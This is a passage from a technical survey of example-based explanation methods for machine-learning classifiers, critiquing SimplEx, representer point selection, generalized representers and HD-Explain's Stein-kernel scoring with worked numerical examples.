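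Suppose the test point is at (2, 1) and the corpus examples are at (1, 1), (1, 1.2) and (5, 1). Averaging the two nearest examples gives (1, 1.1), which is about one unit from the test point. SimplEx instead gives a weight of 3/4 to (1, 1) and 1/4 to (5, 1), which reconstructs the test point exactly. The example at (1, 1.2) is much closer to the test point than (5, 1) but gets no weight. A SimplEx weight therefore measures an example's share in the reconstruction, not its similarity to the test point.

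Crabbé and colleagues tested the reconstructions on a classifier that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. SimplEx explained almost all the variation in the representations and the logits, and about five corpus examples per test point were enough. Averages of nearest neighbours were less accurate, and using more than a small optimal number of neighbours made them worse because it included irrelevant examples in the average.

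They also tried using influence scores as the weights. For each test digit, they computed the influence of every corpus example on the prediction, kept the most helpful examples, and weighted them in proportion to their scores. The resulting mixtures approximated the test representations much less well than SimplEx's did. This is expected, because an influence score estimates how the loss responds to reweighting an example, and nothing in its derivation makes the scores add up to a representation. The experiment shows that influence scores can't replace SimplEx's weights for approximating representations, but a similar experiment with retraining would be needed to test whether SimplEx's weights can estimate the effect of reweighting examples on the loss.

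SimplEx's most unusual feature is that the user can choose the corpus. A doctor can ask for an explanation in terms of patients they know, even if the model never trained on them. Crabbé and colleagues trained a model on American prostate cancer patients and then applied it to British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. With an American corpus, large residuals identified the British patients in a mixed group more reliably than distances to nearest neighbours did. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus produced a reassuring explanation, made up of similar patients with correct predictions. When the corpus was British, the model had also misclassified the most heavily weighted patient, which was a reason to doubt the prediction.

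Explanations based on a corpus of examples are useful, but they are instance attribution only if the corpus comes from the training set. Otherwise they describe how the model represents familiar cases without identifying the examples it learned from.

The weights may also not be unique. If one corpus representation lies halfway between two others, SimplEx can split its weight equally between those two without changing the reconstruction. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus representation is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. But a corpus that meets this condition can have at most one more example than there are latent dimensions. Both of their classifiers had 50 latent dimensions, so the limit was 51 examples, and they used 100 and 1,000. Even when SimplEx gives one patient a weight of 66 percent, another set of patients might explain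 the same representation equally well.

### Representer points

SimplEx rebuilds the test point's representation. Representer point selection instead rebuilds the last layer's weights, and so ties the explanation to what the layer learned from each training example. Yeh and colleagues start from a network that minimises its average loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the last layer's weights, called an L2 penalty:

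(1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖²

Here n is the number of training examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and wⱼ holds the weights for class j. Write hᵢ for the representation of training example i and Φⱼ(xᵢ) = wⱼ·hᵢ for its logit for class j. When training reaches a point where the derivative with respect to wⱼ is zero,

(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂Φⱼ) hᵢ + 2λwⱼ = 0

Solving for wⱼ gives

wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ hᵢ, where αᵢⱼ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φⱼ

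The weights of each class are therefore a sum of training representations. Taking the dot product of both sides with the test point's representation h turns the logit into a sum over training examples:

Φⱼ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ (hᵢ·h)

The number αᵢⱼ is the representer value of example i for class j. Yeh and colleagues also use this name for the whole term αᵢⱼ(hᵢ·h), but calling that the example's contribution is clearer. An example contributes a lot to a logit only if its representer value is large and its representation has a large dot product with the test point's.

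The derivation needs the gradient to be zero only for the last layer. Unlike the derivation of influence functions, it doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum or that the Hessian has an inverse.

The decomposition of the ridge example is a special case of this formula. With three examples, setting λ to 1/6 gives the same solution as the original objective and makes 2λn equal to 1. If the loss is half the squared error, each representer value is the residual, and the contributions at x = 3 are again 3 from A and nothing from B or C.

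The sum is exact only if the gradient is zero, and it is sensitive to small departures from zero. Suppose training had stopped at a slope of 0.99 instead of 1. The residuals would be 1.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the contributions at x = 3 would add up to 3.42. That is 15 percent more than the actual output of 2.97, although the slope is off by only 1 percent.

The same sensitivity probably explains a failure that Crabbé and colleagues report. They used representer values to approximate the logits of their two classifiers, and the approximations were worse than guessing the average logit. The R² score, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for guessing the average, was about −7 for the digits model and about −66 million for the prostate cancer model. They attribute this to summing over the corpus instead of the full training set, and to deep networks rarely reaching a point where the gradient is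 zero. The difference between the two scores suggests that the penalty also mattered. The formula divides by 2λ, and λ was only 0.00001 in the cancer model, so it multiplied any error by 50,000. Yeh and colleagues recommend adjusting the last layer until its gradient is very close to zero before computing the values, so these results are better evidence of misuse than of a flaw in the method.

### Positive and negative values, and the refitted layer

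Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive representer values excitatory, because similarity to them raises the logit, and those with negative values inhibitory. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example always excites its own class and inhibits the others, and it does so more strongly the worse the model fits it. This is because its representer values are proportional to the negative derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which equals the target (1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class) minus the predicted probability. For example, if the model gives a training image labelled "zebra" a probability of 0.9 for zebra and 0.08 for horse, the image's representer values are proportional to 0.1 for zebra and −0.08 for horse.

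Most networks were not trained with this exact penalty, or did not converge precisely. Retraining the whole network could produce a different model. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only the last layer, with the penalty, to match the original network's probabilities. This problem is convex, so an optimizer can find the minimum quickly. A smaller λ gives a closer match but can take longer to converge.

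The refit replaces the label with the original network's probability as the target, so an example's value becomes proportional to the original probability minus the refitted one. The penalty usually makes the refitted layer less confident, so a training example tends to excite whichever class the original network predicted for it, whatever its label. The labels affect the explanation only through what the original network learned from them.

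Yeh and colleagues checked the refit on an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The probabilities they rebuilt from the representer sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones, for both training and test images. This shows that the method preserves confident predictions, but the check is less informative about uncertain ones because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Their best demonstration concerns a classifier of animal photographs that mistook antelopes for deer. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for the antelope class. Each of the four showed antelopes alongside a larger animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and carried the other animal's label. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the model learned from these images to suppress "antelope", and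 they suggest allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing images. The diagnosis is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without the four images, so they did not show that the images caused the mistakes.

"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" also compared representer points with influence functions. For over 30 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, every training example had an influence of exactly zero, so influence functions could not rank them. This happens when the model is so confident that the test loss is flat. Representer points explain the logit, which doesn't flatten in the same way. Influence functions can also explain a logit, so the difference in results is partly due to the choice of target.

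The representer sum can also show which part of a test image a training example bears on, as well as how much the example contributes. Differentiating the sum with respect to the test input splits the logit's sensitivity to each pixel into one map per training example. For a test image of a zebra, the overall map highlighted the animal's face, and the training image with the clearest face contributed the map that focused on it most strongly.

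### The same examples for every test point

The antelope case also illustrates the main criticism of representer points. Twelve test images had the same four training images near the top of their lists. This overlap is helpful if the images share a cause, but it also happens because a training example's representer value doesn't depend on the test point. Only the dot product does, and it may hardly vary among test points in the same class.

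Suppose two test images from one class have the representations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Training example M is at (9, 1) and has a representer value of 0.5 for the class, because the model fits it badly. Example N is at (10, −1) and has a value of 0.02, because the model fits it well.

| | Dot product with (10, 1) | Contribution | Dot product with (10, −1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, value 0.5 | 91 | 45.5 | 89 | 44.5 |
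| N, value 0.02 | 99 | 1.98 | 101 | 2.02 |

N has exactly the same representation as the second test image, but M ranks far above it for both test images. The values differ by a factor of 25, while the dot products all lie between 89 and 101. This is common because training tends to gather the examples of a class together in latent space. The explanation then becomes class-level, with much the same badly fitted examples appearing for every test point in the class.

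Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) made this criticism in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, and added that the refitted network can disagree with the original. Their method requires neither the penalised refit nor a zero gradient. They use a first-order expansion to approximate how the gradient changes near the trained parameters, and derive new weights for the training examples from this. This brings the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, back into the calculation, but only for the last layer. They report that the resulting examples match individual test points better, though the evidence was mostly a visual comparison of examples. The gain over other methods in finding mislabeled data was small.

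Dropping the representer values would also make the explanations more specific to the test point, but it would leave only the plain latent dot product, without the values' information about what the model learned from each example. Influence functions have the same difficulty with outliers. Barshan and colleagues addressed it by limiting the size of the change to the model.

### A common form for kernel and influence methods

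Representer points score each training example by multiplying a weight that depends only on the example by a kernel that compares it with the test point. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, argue that every reasonable score should have this form. They call such scores generalized representers, and they derive the form from five requirements:

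- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the test point can't make the score jump.
- **Self-explanation:** a training example that has a score of zero for its own prediction has a score of zero for every other prediction.
- **Symmetric zero:** if two examples have non-zero scores for themselves, and one has a score of zero for the other, then the reverse score is also zero.
- **Symmetric cycle:** multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples, such as from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, gives the same product in both directions.
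- **Irreducibility:** for any group of training examples, the matrix of their scores for one another has a determinant that isn't negative.

They prove that a score meets all five requirements if and only if it equals αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where αᵢ is a fixed weight for each training example and K is a continuous positive-definite kernel. Such a score satisfies the cycle requirement because going round the loop in either direction multiplies the same three weights by the same three kernel values. It is harder to prove that no other kind of score meets all five requirements.

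The theorem is only as convincing as its requirements. Self-explanation is natural enough, but it is hard to see why someone who had not already decided to use kernels would insist on the cycle rule. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, which describes the rule without giving much reason to adopt it. Read literally, irreducibility also rules out negative weights, because the determinant for a group of one is just the example's score for itself. This excludes the negative values that Yeh and colleagues considered so informative, even though the theorem allows any real weight.

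The theorem also bears on the criticism of class-level explanations, because any method that meets its requirements, not just representer points, uses a weight that stays the same for every test point. A user who finds this unacceptable has to reject at least one requirement or choose a kernel that varies enough between test points to outweigh the fixed weight.

A sixth requirement, efficiency, is that the scores add up to the model's output. Tsai and colleagues leave it out of the theorem because it holds exactly only when a weighted sum of kernel terms can reproduce the model. When that isn't possible, they fit the closest sum they can, as the representer point method does when it refits the last layer.

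### Influence functions as a weight times a kernel

Several familiar methods are generalized representers with different kernels. The last-layer kernel, which gives representer points, is the dot product of two examples' latent representations. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the derivatives of the model's output for each example with respect to all the model's parameters. Two examples are similar under this kernel if a small change to the parameters that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. The influence-function kernel puts the inverse Hessian between the same two derivatives.

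The chain rule shows why influence functions fit. The gradient of an example's loss equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. The first factor is a single number that doesn't depend on the test point, so it serves as the weight. The second factor is part of the kernel. In the ridge example, the weight is the residual and the kernel is the product of the two inputs divided by the Hessian.

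In that model, even the exact leave-one-out effect is a weight times a kernel. The table uses the variant where A's label is 1.55 and C's is 3.15. In every row, an example's score is its weight times the product of its input and the test input.

| Score | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decomposition | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Influence estimate | 0.037 | 0 | 0.010 |
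| Exact removal | 0.039 | 0 | 0.025 |

These rankings differ only because of their weights. The same holds for ridge regression with many parameters, except that the kernel for influence and removal then includes the inverse Hessian. The weight for exact removal is the residual divided by one minus the leverage. Deep networks have no such formula for removal, but the example shows that a score can have the form of a kernel method and still be causal.

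TracIn sums a generalized representer from each checkpoint. Because each checkpoint has its own weights and tangent kernel, the total is not, in general, a single generalized representer.

Tsai and colleagues compared different weights and kernels by retraining. For each test point, they deleted up to 10 percent of the training set, starting with the examples that a method scored as most harmful to the prediction. They then measured how much the model's score for the test point rose. They used small convolutional networks with two classes, on two image datasets and two text datasets: Toxicity, which contains online comments, and AG News, which contains news articles. Some of their methods used tracked weights, which add up the derivative of the loss at each training step that used the example. A larger number is better:

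| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel, tracked weights | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel, tracked weights | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence kernel, tracked weights | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
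| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

The choice of weights mattered about as much as the choice of kernel. Representer points and the second method in the table that uses the last layer share a kernel, but tracked weights more than tripled the result on Toxicity and raised it by over a third on both image datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss derivatives become less informative once training has converged, whereas tracked weights also reflect earlier training. Replacing the last-layer kernel with the tangent kernel made little difference on MNIST but improved results on the other three datasets. Latent representations therefore leave out useful information from the rest of the network, at least for predicting the effect of deletions.

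The influence kernel did best on images among the methods with tracked weights, but poorly on text. The poor text results seem more likely to come from the inverse Hessian, or the way Tsai and colleagues approximated it, than from the reason they suggest, which is that they could compute the kernel only for the last layer of the text models. The plain last-layer kernel, with the same weights and no Hessian, scored 1.34 on Toxicity, compared with 0.42 for the influence kernel.

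Influence functions are also kernel methods, so the usual contrast between the two is misleading. It is more useful to divide methods by whether their kernel uses parameter gradients. Scores that use these gradients can estimate how the model would respond to a change in its training, though the estimate may be poor. Without gradients, a score compares examples as the finished model represents them, and any claim about training needs separate evidence.

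The dot product of latent representations is both a similarity measure and a gradient kernel. A logit is the dot product of the last layer's weights and the latent representation, so its derivative with respect to those weights is the representation itself. The latent dot product is therefore the tangent kernel of a network whose other layers are frozen, and a forward pass is enough to compute it. Euclidean distance, cosine and SimplEx use the same representations but have no such link to training. Input gradients, which hold every parameter fixed, are even less closely related to the influence function.

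## HD-Explain: a kernel made from the model's input gradients

Sarvmaili and colleagues object to explaining a prediction through the model's parameters. Stochastic gradient descent trains a network in many small steps, each based on a different batch of examples, so the effects of all the examples mix together. Isolating one example's contribution requires either an approximation, as in influence functions, or access to the training run, as in TracIn. Sarvmaili and colleagues argue that either choice reduces accuracy or requires a great deal of computation.

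HD-Explain treats a trained classifier as an estimate of the distribution behind its training data, and compares two examples under that estimate. It does this with the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which statisticians use to test whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. Calculating the discrepancy produces a number for every pair of examples, and HD-Explain uses that number as the relevance score.

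The complaint about approximations is fair, because influence functions agreed poorly with retraining in Bae and colleagues' experiments. But HD-Explain also relies on its own approximations.

### Stein's identity

Let p(x) be a smooth probability density, and let s(x) be the derivative of log p(x) with respect to x. Statisticians call s(x) the score function, which is unrelated to a relevance score. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, so s(x) = −x. This gradient points towards the peak and grows in magnitude with distance from it. The score function doesn't depend on the constant that makes the density integrate to one, because a constant factor disappears when we differentiate the logarithm. This helps with complicated models, where that constant is often impossible to compute.

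The Stein operator uses s to turn any smooth function φ into another function:

A φ(x) = s(x) φ(x) + φ′(x)

Stein's identity is the fact that A φ(x) averages to zero over samples from p. This average is the integral of p(x) A φ(x), which is the derivative of p(x)φ(x). The integral therefore equals the difference between the values of p(x)φ(x) at the two ends, and both values are zero if p(x)φ(x) goes to zero far from the centre.

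With the bell curve and φ(x) = x, the operator gives 1 − x². Samples from the curve have an average x² of 1, so the result averages to zero. Samples with mean 0 and variance 4 would average −3, which shows that they don't come from the curve. But φ(x) = 1 gives −x, which averages to zero for both sets of samples. Since a single function can miss a difference, a reliable test needs many functions.

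The Stein discrepancy is the largest violation of the identity over a chosen set of functions. Finding the largest violation is usually a hard optimisation problem. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, made it easy by using functions built from a kernel k, with a limit on their overall size. The squared maximum then has a closed form:

S(q, p) = average of κ(a, b) over independent pairs a, b drawn from q

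Here q is the distribution of the data and p is the model. The function κ comes from applying the Stein operator to k twice, once for each of its arguments:

κ(a, b) = Σᵢ ∂²k/∂aᵢ∂bᵢ + k(a, b) s(a)·s(b) + ∇ₐk(a, b)·s(b) + ∇_b k(a, b)·s(a)

Liu and colleagues prove that κ is a positive-definite kernel, now known as a Stein kernel. They also prove that, under mild conditions, S is zero only if the data and the model have the same distribution.

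For the bell curve and an RBF kernel of width 1, fixing a at 0 gives κ(0, b) = (1 − 2b²) exp(−b²/2). This is positive when b is within about 0.71 of zero and negative further out. Averaged over the curve, it is exactly zero. If the samples bunch too tightly around zero, the average rises above zero.

### The kernel for a classifier

The Stein kernel needs the gradient of the joint log-density, log P(x, y) = log P(y|x) + log P(x). A classifier gives P(y|x), the probability of a label for a given input, but not P(x), which describes how common the input is. Sarvmaili and colleagues simplify the calculation by setting the gradient of log P(x) to zero and treating the label as continuous.

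They write each label as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and attach it to the input. If f(x) is the list of the model's class probabilities, log P(y|x) equals y·log f(x). Differentiating with respect to x and then y gives

s(x, y) = [∇ₓ log f(x)_y , log f(x)]

The first part is the input gradient for the example's label, and the second contains the log-probability of each class. The paper's appendix uses the probabilities themselves in the second part, but the derivative of y·log f(x) with respect to y is log f(x). The vector has one entry per input dimension and one per class. It depends on only one example, so users can compute it once for each training example and store it.

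Sarvmaili and colleagues use an RBF kernel by default. Written as k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), where γ is 1/(2σ²), it lets us collect the terms of κ into

κ(a, b) = k(a, b) [2γD − 4γ²‖a − b‖² + s(a)·s(b) + 2γ(a − b)·(s(a) − s(b))]

Here a and b each contain an input and its label, and D is the total number of input and label dimensions.

The part with D and the squared distance is ordinary similarity and contains no gradient. The paper's appendix omits the distance term and gives only 2γD k(a, b), which is always positive. With the distance term included, this part is negative when the squared distance exceeds D/(2γ).

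The product s(a)·s(b) depends on the model. It is large when similar changes to the two inputs would make their labels more probable, and when the model assigns low probability to the same classes for both.

The last part combines the two terms that contain a derivative of k. The product of the test point's gradient with b − a estimates how the test point's log-probability would change if the point moved towards the training example and the model stayed the same. The term enters κ with a minus sign, so it lowers the score when that move would make the model more confident. The formula therefore supports a narrower reading than the conjecture by Sarvmaili and colleagues that the two terms reflect how the test prediction would change if there were a training example closer to the test point.

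The whole bracket is multiplied by k(a, b), so two examples that are far apart for the chosen γ score near zero, however similarly the model treats them. On a synthetic dataset of 500 points in two dimensions, Sarvmaili and colleagues found that only a few training examples scored highly for a given test point. An RBF kernel that didn't use the model would tend to give the same result. γ also affects how much the model matters. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions and 10 classes, so when a and b are identical, the first part of the bracket is 3,082 with γ = 0.5, compared with 2 with γ = 1/3,082.

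### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with one input x gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the sigmoid of x, and γ is 0.5. At the test point x = 1, this probability is 0.73, so HD-Explain labels the test point as class 1. With one input dimension and two classes, D is 3.

The input gradient at the test point is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, because the slope of the log-sigmoid is one minus the sigmoid. The log-probabilities are −1.31 for class 0 and −0.31 for class 1. One training example is at 1.5 with label 1, and the other is at 0.8 with label 0. These are the ingredients and the results:

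| | (1.5, class 1) | (0.8, class 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 | −0.69 |
| Log-probabilities of classes 0 and 1 | −1.70, −0.20 | −1.17, −0.37 |
| Squared distance from the test point | 0.25 | 2.04 |
| RBF kernel k(a, b) | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Similarity without gradients | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| k(a, b) s(a)·s(b) | 2.07 | 0.53 |
| Kernel slope times training example's gradient | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Kernel slope times test point's gradient | −0.12 | 0.38 |
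| **Relevance score** | **4.46** | **1.02** |

The example at 0.8 is closer to the test point, but its label adds 2 to the squared distance, and it scores less than a quarter as much as the other example. The other example would also score higher in two variants of the calculation. The scores would be 4.68 and 1.75 with the appendix's shorter first term, and 3.00 and 0.59 with the exact first term and probabilities in place of log-probabilities.

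Setting the input gradients to zero here lowers the first score by only 0.005 and the second by 0.002, because their effects on different terms nearly cancel. The gradients would matter more near a steep decision boundary. But they shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain, while the log-probabilities of the rejected classes grow in magnitude without limit. At x = 5, the gradient for class 1 is 0.007 and the log-probability of class 0 is −5.01.

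Because of the log-probabilities, a training example identical to the test point can score lower than a different one. The identical example, at 1 with label 1, scores 4.90, but one at 1.2 with the same label scores 4.92. The model is slightly more confident about the second example, which makes the product of the log-probabilities larger. As with the dot product of latent representations, the score increases with the size of the vectors as well as their closeness.

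Using the predicted label makes sense when the purpose is to explain the model's prediction, even a wrong one, but it makes the score jump where the prediction changes. For a test point just above zero, the model predicts class 1, and the training example at 1.5 scores 0.55. Just below zero, the model predicts class 0 and the same example scores 0.30, although the input and the probabilities have barely changed. HD-Explain therefore fails the continuity requirement of Tsai and colleagues at decision boundaries, as does an influence score for the loss on the predicted label.

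HD-Explain also works with other kernels. With a linear kernel, k(a, b) = a·b, the Stein kernel becomes

κ(a, b) = D + (a·b)(s(a)·s(b)) + a·s(a) + b·s(b)

The two training examples now score 8.89 and 2.41. The term a·s(a) is the same for every training example, so it can't affect the ranking. The term b·s(b) depends only on the training example, so it favours the same examples for every test point.

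### HD-Explain*

HD-Explain compares raw inputs. Sarvmaili and colleagues also define a variant, HD-Explain*, which replaces the input with h, the latent representation from the last hidden layer. They treat the layers that produce h as an encoder and differentiate only through the linear last layer. The kernel is otherwise the same.

The gradient then has a simple form. If w_c is the last layer's list of weights for class c, and p_c is the probability of that class, then

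∇_h log f_y = w_y − Σ p_c w_c

The gradient is the weight vector of the example's label minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weight vectors. For a label with probability 0.99, the gradient is only 1 percent of the difference between that class's weight vector and the weighted average for the other classes. Two examples with the same label and the same probabilities have identical gradients, so HD-Explain* distinguishes them only by their positions in latent space.

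HD-Explain* therefore modifies latent similarity to also account for the training labels, which affect both the one-hot vector and the gradient. Two training images with the same representation but different labels usually get different scores.

### Does training minimise the Stein discrepancy?

The theoretical case for HD-Explain starts from maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a classifier, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution q to the model distribution p, apart from terms that the parameters can't affect. The KL divergence is the average of log q − log p over the data, and it is zero only if the two distributions match.

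Sarvmaili and colleagues then claim that the KL divergence falls during gradient descent at a rate equal to the Stein discrepancy. They cite Liu and Wang's *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) for this rate. They conclude that a well-trained classifier has the smallest Stein discrepancy from its training data, and that the Stein kernel therefore reflects a connection between the model and those data.

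Liu and Wang's theorem concerns a different process, in which an algorithm moves a set of points until they resemble a sample from a fixed target density p. Each point x moves to x + εφ(x). At the start of the move, the KL divergence from the points' distribution to p changes at a rate of minus the average of A φ(x). In the direction that makes the divergence fall fastest, this rate is minus the Stein discrepancy. *Stein Points* (2018) also states the result with the sample distribution moving and the target fixed.

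Training a classifier, by contrast, keeps the examples fixed and changes the model. In the theorem, ε is the distance the samples move, but Sarvmaili and colleagues describe it as the step size of gradient descent. The theorem doesn't support their claim.

The claim is also false in general. Suppose three quarters of the data form a normal cluster around 0 and the rest form one around 10, both with variance 1. The model is a single normal distribution with variance 1, and training adjusts only its mean. Maximum likelihood puts the mean at 2.5, the average of the data. With an RBF kernel and γ = 0.5, the Stein discrepancy is smallest when the mean is 1. The kernel is almost zero for points in different clusters, so the discrepancy depends almost entirely on pairs within a cluster and weights the clusters by the squares of their shares, 9/16 and 1/16. If training moves the mean from 1 to 2.5,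 the KL divergence falls throughout while the Stein discrepancy rises by 25 percent.

The two measures agree when the model can match the data distribution exactly, because both are then zero at the same parameters. Otherwise, they may favour different parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the Fisher divergence, which is more closely related to the Stein discrepancy and is used to fit models. It is the average squared difference between the log-density gradients of the data and the model, and minimising it is called score matching. Classifiers normally minimise cross-entropy instead.

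Sarvmaili and colleagues also report an experiment on Two Moons, a synthetic dataset of 500 points that form two crescents. They trained a model and computed the Stein discrepancy for the original data and for altered versions. The discrepancy was larger for the altered data, which they describe as rotated and changed in density. But they held the model fixed and changed the data, as in Liu and Wang's theorem, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing the parameters reduces the discrepancy.

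Even if training did minimise the discrepancy, a high score for a pair would not necessarily mean support. The discrepancy is the average of κ over pairs of training examples, so a pair with a high value adds to the measured mismatch between the data and the model. Liu and colleagues note that under a perfect fit the values of κ for any fixed point average to zero, so every test point would have negative scores to balance its positive ones. HD-Explain's interpretation of the highest values as "predictive support" depends on κ being a similarity measure that uses the model, which is true without this theory.

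### The missing input density

Sarvmaili and colleagues admit that setting the gradient of log P(x) to zero "appears hasty". They defend it by assuming that the model's inputs have the same distribution as the data, so the input distribution can't contribute to the discrepancy. They then treat the data distribution as uniform over the dataset, since each example is equally likely to come up. They add in the appendix that the method only compares real observations, such as photographs, and never random points in pixel space. They don't recommend the shortcut for other uses of the Stein discrepancy.

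The first part of this defence confuses two ways of writing the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues first define it by comparing the gradients of the model's and the data's log-densities. If the model and the data have the same input density, its gradient cancels in this comparison. But the data's gradient is unknown, so they use Stein's identity to remove it, which leads to the four-term kernel. That kernel contains the model's full joint gradient, including the part from the input density, which no longer cancels.

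A uniform distribution over the dataset doesn't make the gradient zero either, because it consists of isolated points and has no density to differentiate. The gradient is zero only where a density is flat over a continuous region. The density of real images isn't flat, since a photograph with random static added is far less likely to occur than the original. A density that is flat over the allowed range of pixel values also stops abruptly at the edges, where Stein's identity requires p(x)φ(x) to vanish.

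The omitted gradient can be larger than the one HD-Explain keeps. If the inputs in the worked example came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient of log P(x) at the test point would be −1, compared with 0.27 from the classifier. Including it would change the two scores from 4.46 and 1.02 to 5.05 and 1.46. The two scores stay in the same order here, but they might not in other cases.

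### Labels treated as continuous

The second simplification treats a label as if it could vary smoothly between classes. Sarvmaili and colleagues say that handling discrete labels properly would take much more computation. They also argue that real data, such as images, don't densely fill the space of possible values either, so labels differ only in being sparser.

Having few samples from a smooth density is a different problem from having a variable that can take only a few values. The standard Stein operator assumes a smooth density, so it can't handle probability concentrated at single points, and one-hot labels have all their probability at such points. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) met this problem when using a Stein discrepancy to monitor the safety of agents that learn by trial and error. It measured each run's cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and capped higher values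 at 1, so many runs landed exactly on 0 or 1. It therefore treated these two endpoints separately from the costs in between.

To see how much this matters, suppose every example has the same input and only the labels vary, with 90 percent of them class 1. Model X correctly gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, and model Y gives it 0.5. With γ = 0.5 and two label dimensions, HD-Explain's kernel has the following values for same-label and different-label pairs. Each average weights the same-label value by 0.82, the fraction of pairs whose labels match.

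| | Same label | Different labels | Average over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, which is correct | 7.31 | 1.95 | 6.35 |
| Model Y, which is wrong | 2.96 | 0.35 | 2.49 |

A valid discrepancy would be zero for X and positive for Y, but this one is larger for the correct model. The label part of the gradient is the vector of log-probabilities, and the average is smallest when that vector is shortest, which happens when all classes are equally probable. In this setting, the simplified discrepancy is smallest at equal probabilities whatever the data, so a well-trained classifier can't be minimising it.

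### Stricter Stein discrepancies for classifiers

The appendix to the HD-Explain paper notes that rigorous replacements exist for both simplifications and leaves them to future work. Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, handle the missing input density by differentiating log P(y|x) only with respect to y, so log P(x) is not needed. A second kernel compares the inputs, which lets the test detect a model that is wrong for only some of them. They prove that, as the sample grows, the test will eventually detect any wrong conditional model, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

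Their main tests require a continuous y, although they note that the approach can be extended to class labels. They tested a model that predicts where New York taxis drop passengers off, given the pick-up location. One version of the test also returns the pick-up locations where the model fits badly, which is a form of explanation but doesn't identify training examples that support a prediction.

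For discrete variables, a 2018 method by Yang and colleagues replaces derivatives with differences between the probabilities of different values. For two classes, the gradient becomes 1 − P(other class)/P(label). *Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions* (2020) instead converts the discrete distribution and its samples into continuous ones, then applies a Stein discrepancy to those. HD-Explain skips that conversion and uses the one-hot vectors as they are.

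Matteucci and Kalinke (2026), in *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, apply the conditional approach to many kinds of labels, including the discrete labels of a classifier. Their discrepancy is zero if and only if the model gives the correct conditional distribution for almost every input, and it does not require knowing the input density. For discrete labels, they use the differences that Yang and colleagues introduced. In the case with 90 percent of labels in class 1, with the same label kernel as before, the squared discrepancy is 0 for model X and 0.81 for model Y.

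We apply their kernel to the earlier worked example, with the same RBF kernels for inputs and labels. The training example at 1.5 with label 1 scores 0.76, and the one at 0.8 with label 0 scores −1.89. The second example counts against the prediction because it is nearby and has the opposite label, whereas HD-Explain gave it a positive score. An example at 0.8 with label 1 would score 0.85. At that point the model gives label 0 a probability of 0.31 and label 1 a probability of 0.69, so the average score weighted by these probabilities is zero, as it should be when labels are drawn from the model's predictions.

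The stricter kernel, which comes from a discrepancy that is valid for a classifier, contains no input gradients and depends on the model only through its probabilities at the two inputs. HD-Explain's kernel has input gradients because Sarvmaili and colleagues treat the classifier as a joint model of inputs and labels, which it isn't. Matteucci and Kalinke list HD-Explain among the applications of the earlier conditional discrepancy by Jitkrittum and colleagues, but the method uses the unconditional one.

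For a classifier, the stricter kernel takes little computation, since it requires only the probabilities from a forward pass and a few kernel values for each pair. A bigger drawback for explanation is that, with more than two classes, the method arranges the classes in an arbitrary circle and compares each with its neighbours. The discrepancy is zero only for a correct model, whatever the order, but the order can change the scores of individual pairs. With ten classes, the most relevant training example for a photograph of a cat could depend on whether "deer" or "dog" came next in the list.

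The kernel can also produce extreme values, because calculating the difference for an example involves dividing by the probability of its label. If the model gave a training label a probability of 0.001, the ratio would be 999. Matteucci and Kalinke designed the kernel to test whole models, and their experiments used simulated protein angles and rankings of six items. It is still unknown how well the kernel would pick out examples for a user.

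### No decomposition and no removal

HD-Explain could still be useful even though its theory fails, because a similarity measure can return helpful examples without being a valid way to test a model. Experiments are needed to show whether HD-Explain does. But without the theory, there is less reason to treat its score as more than a measure of similarity.

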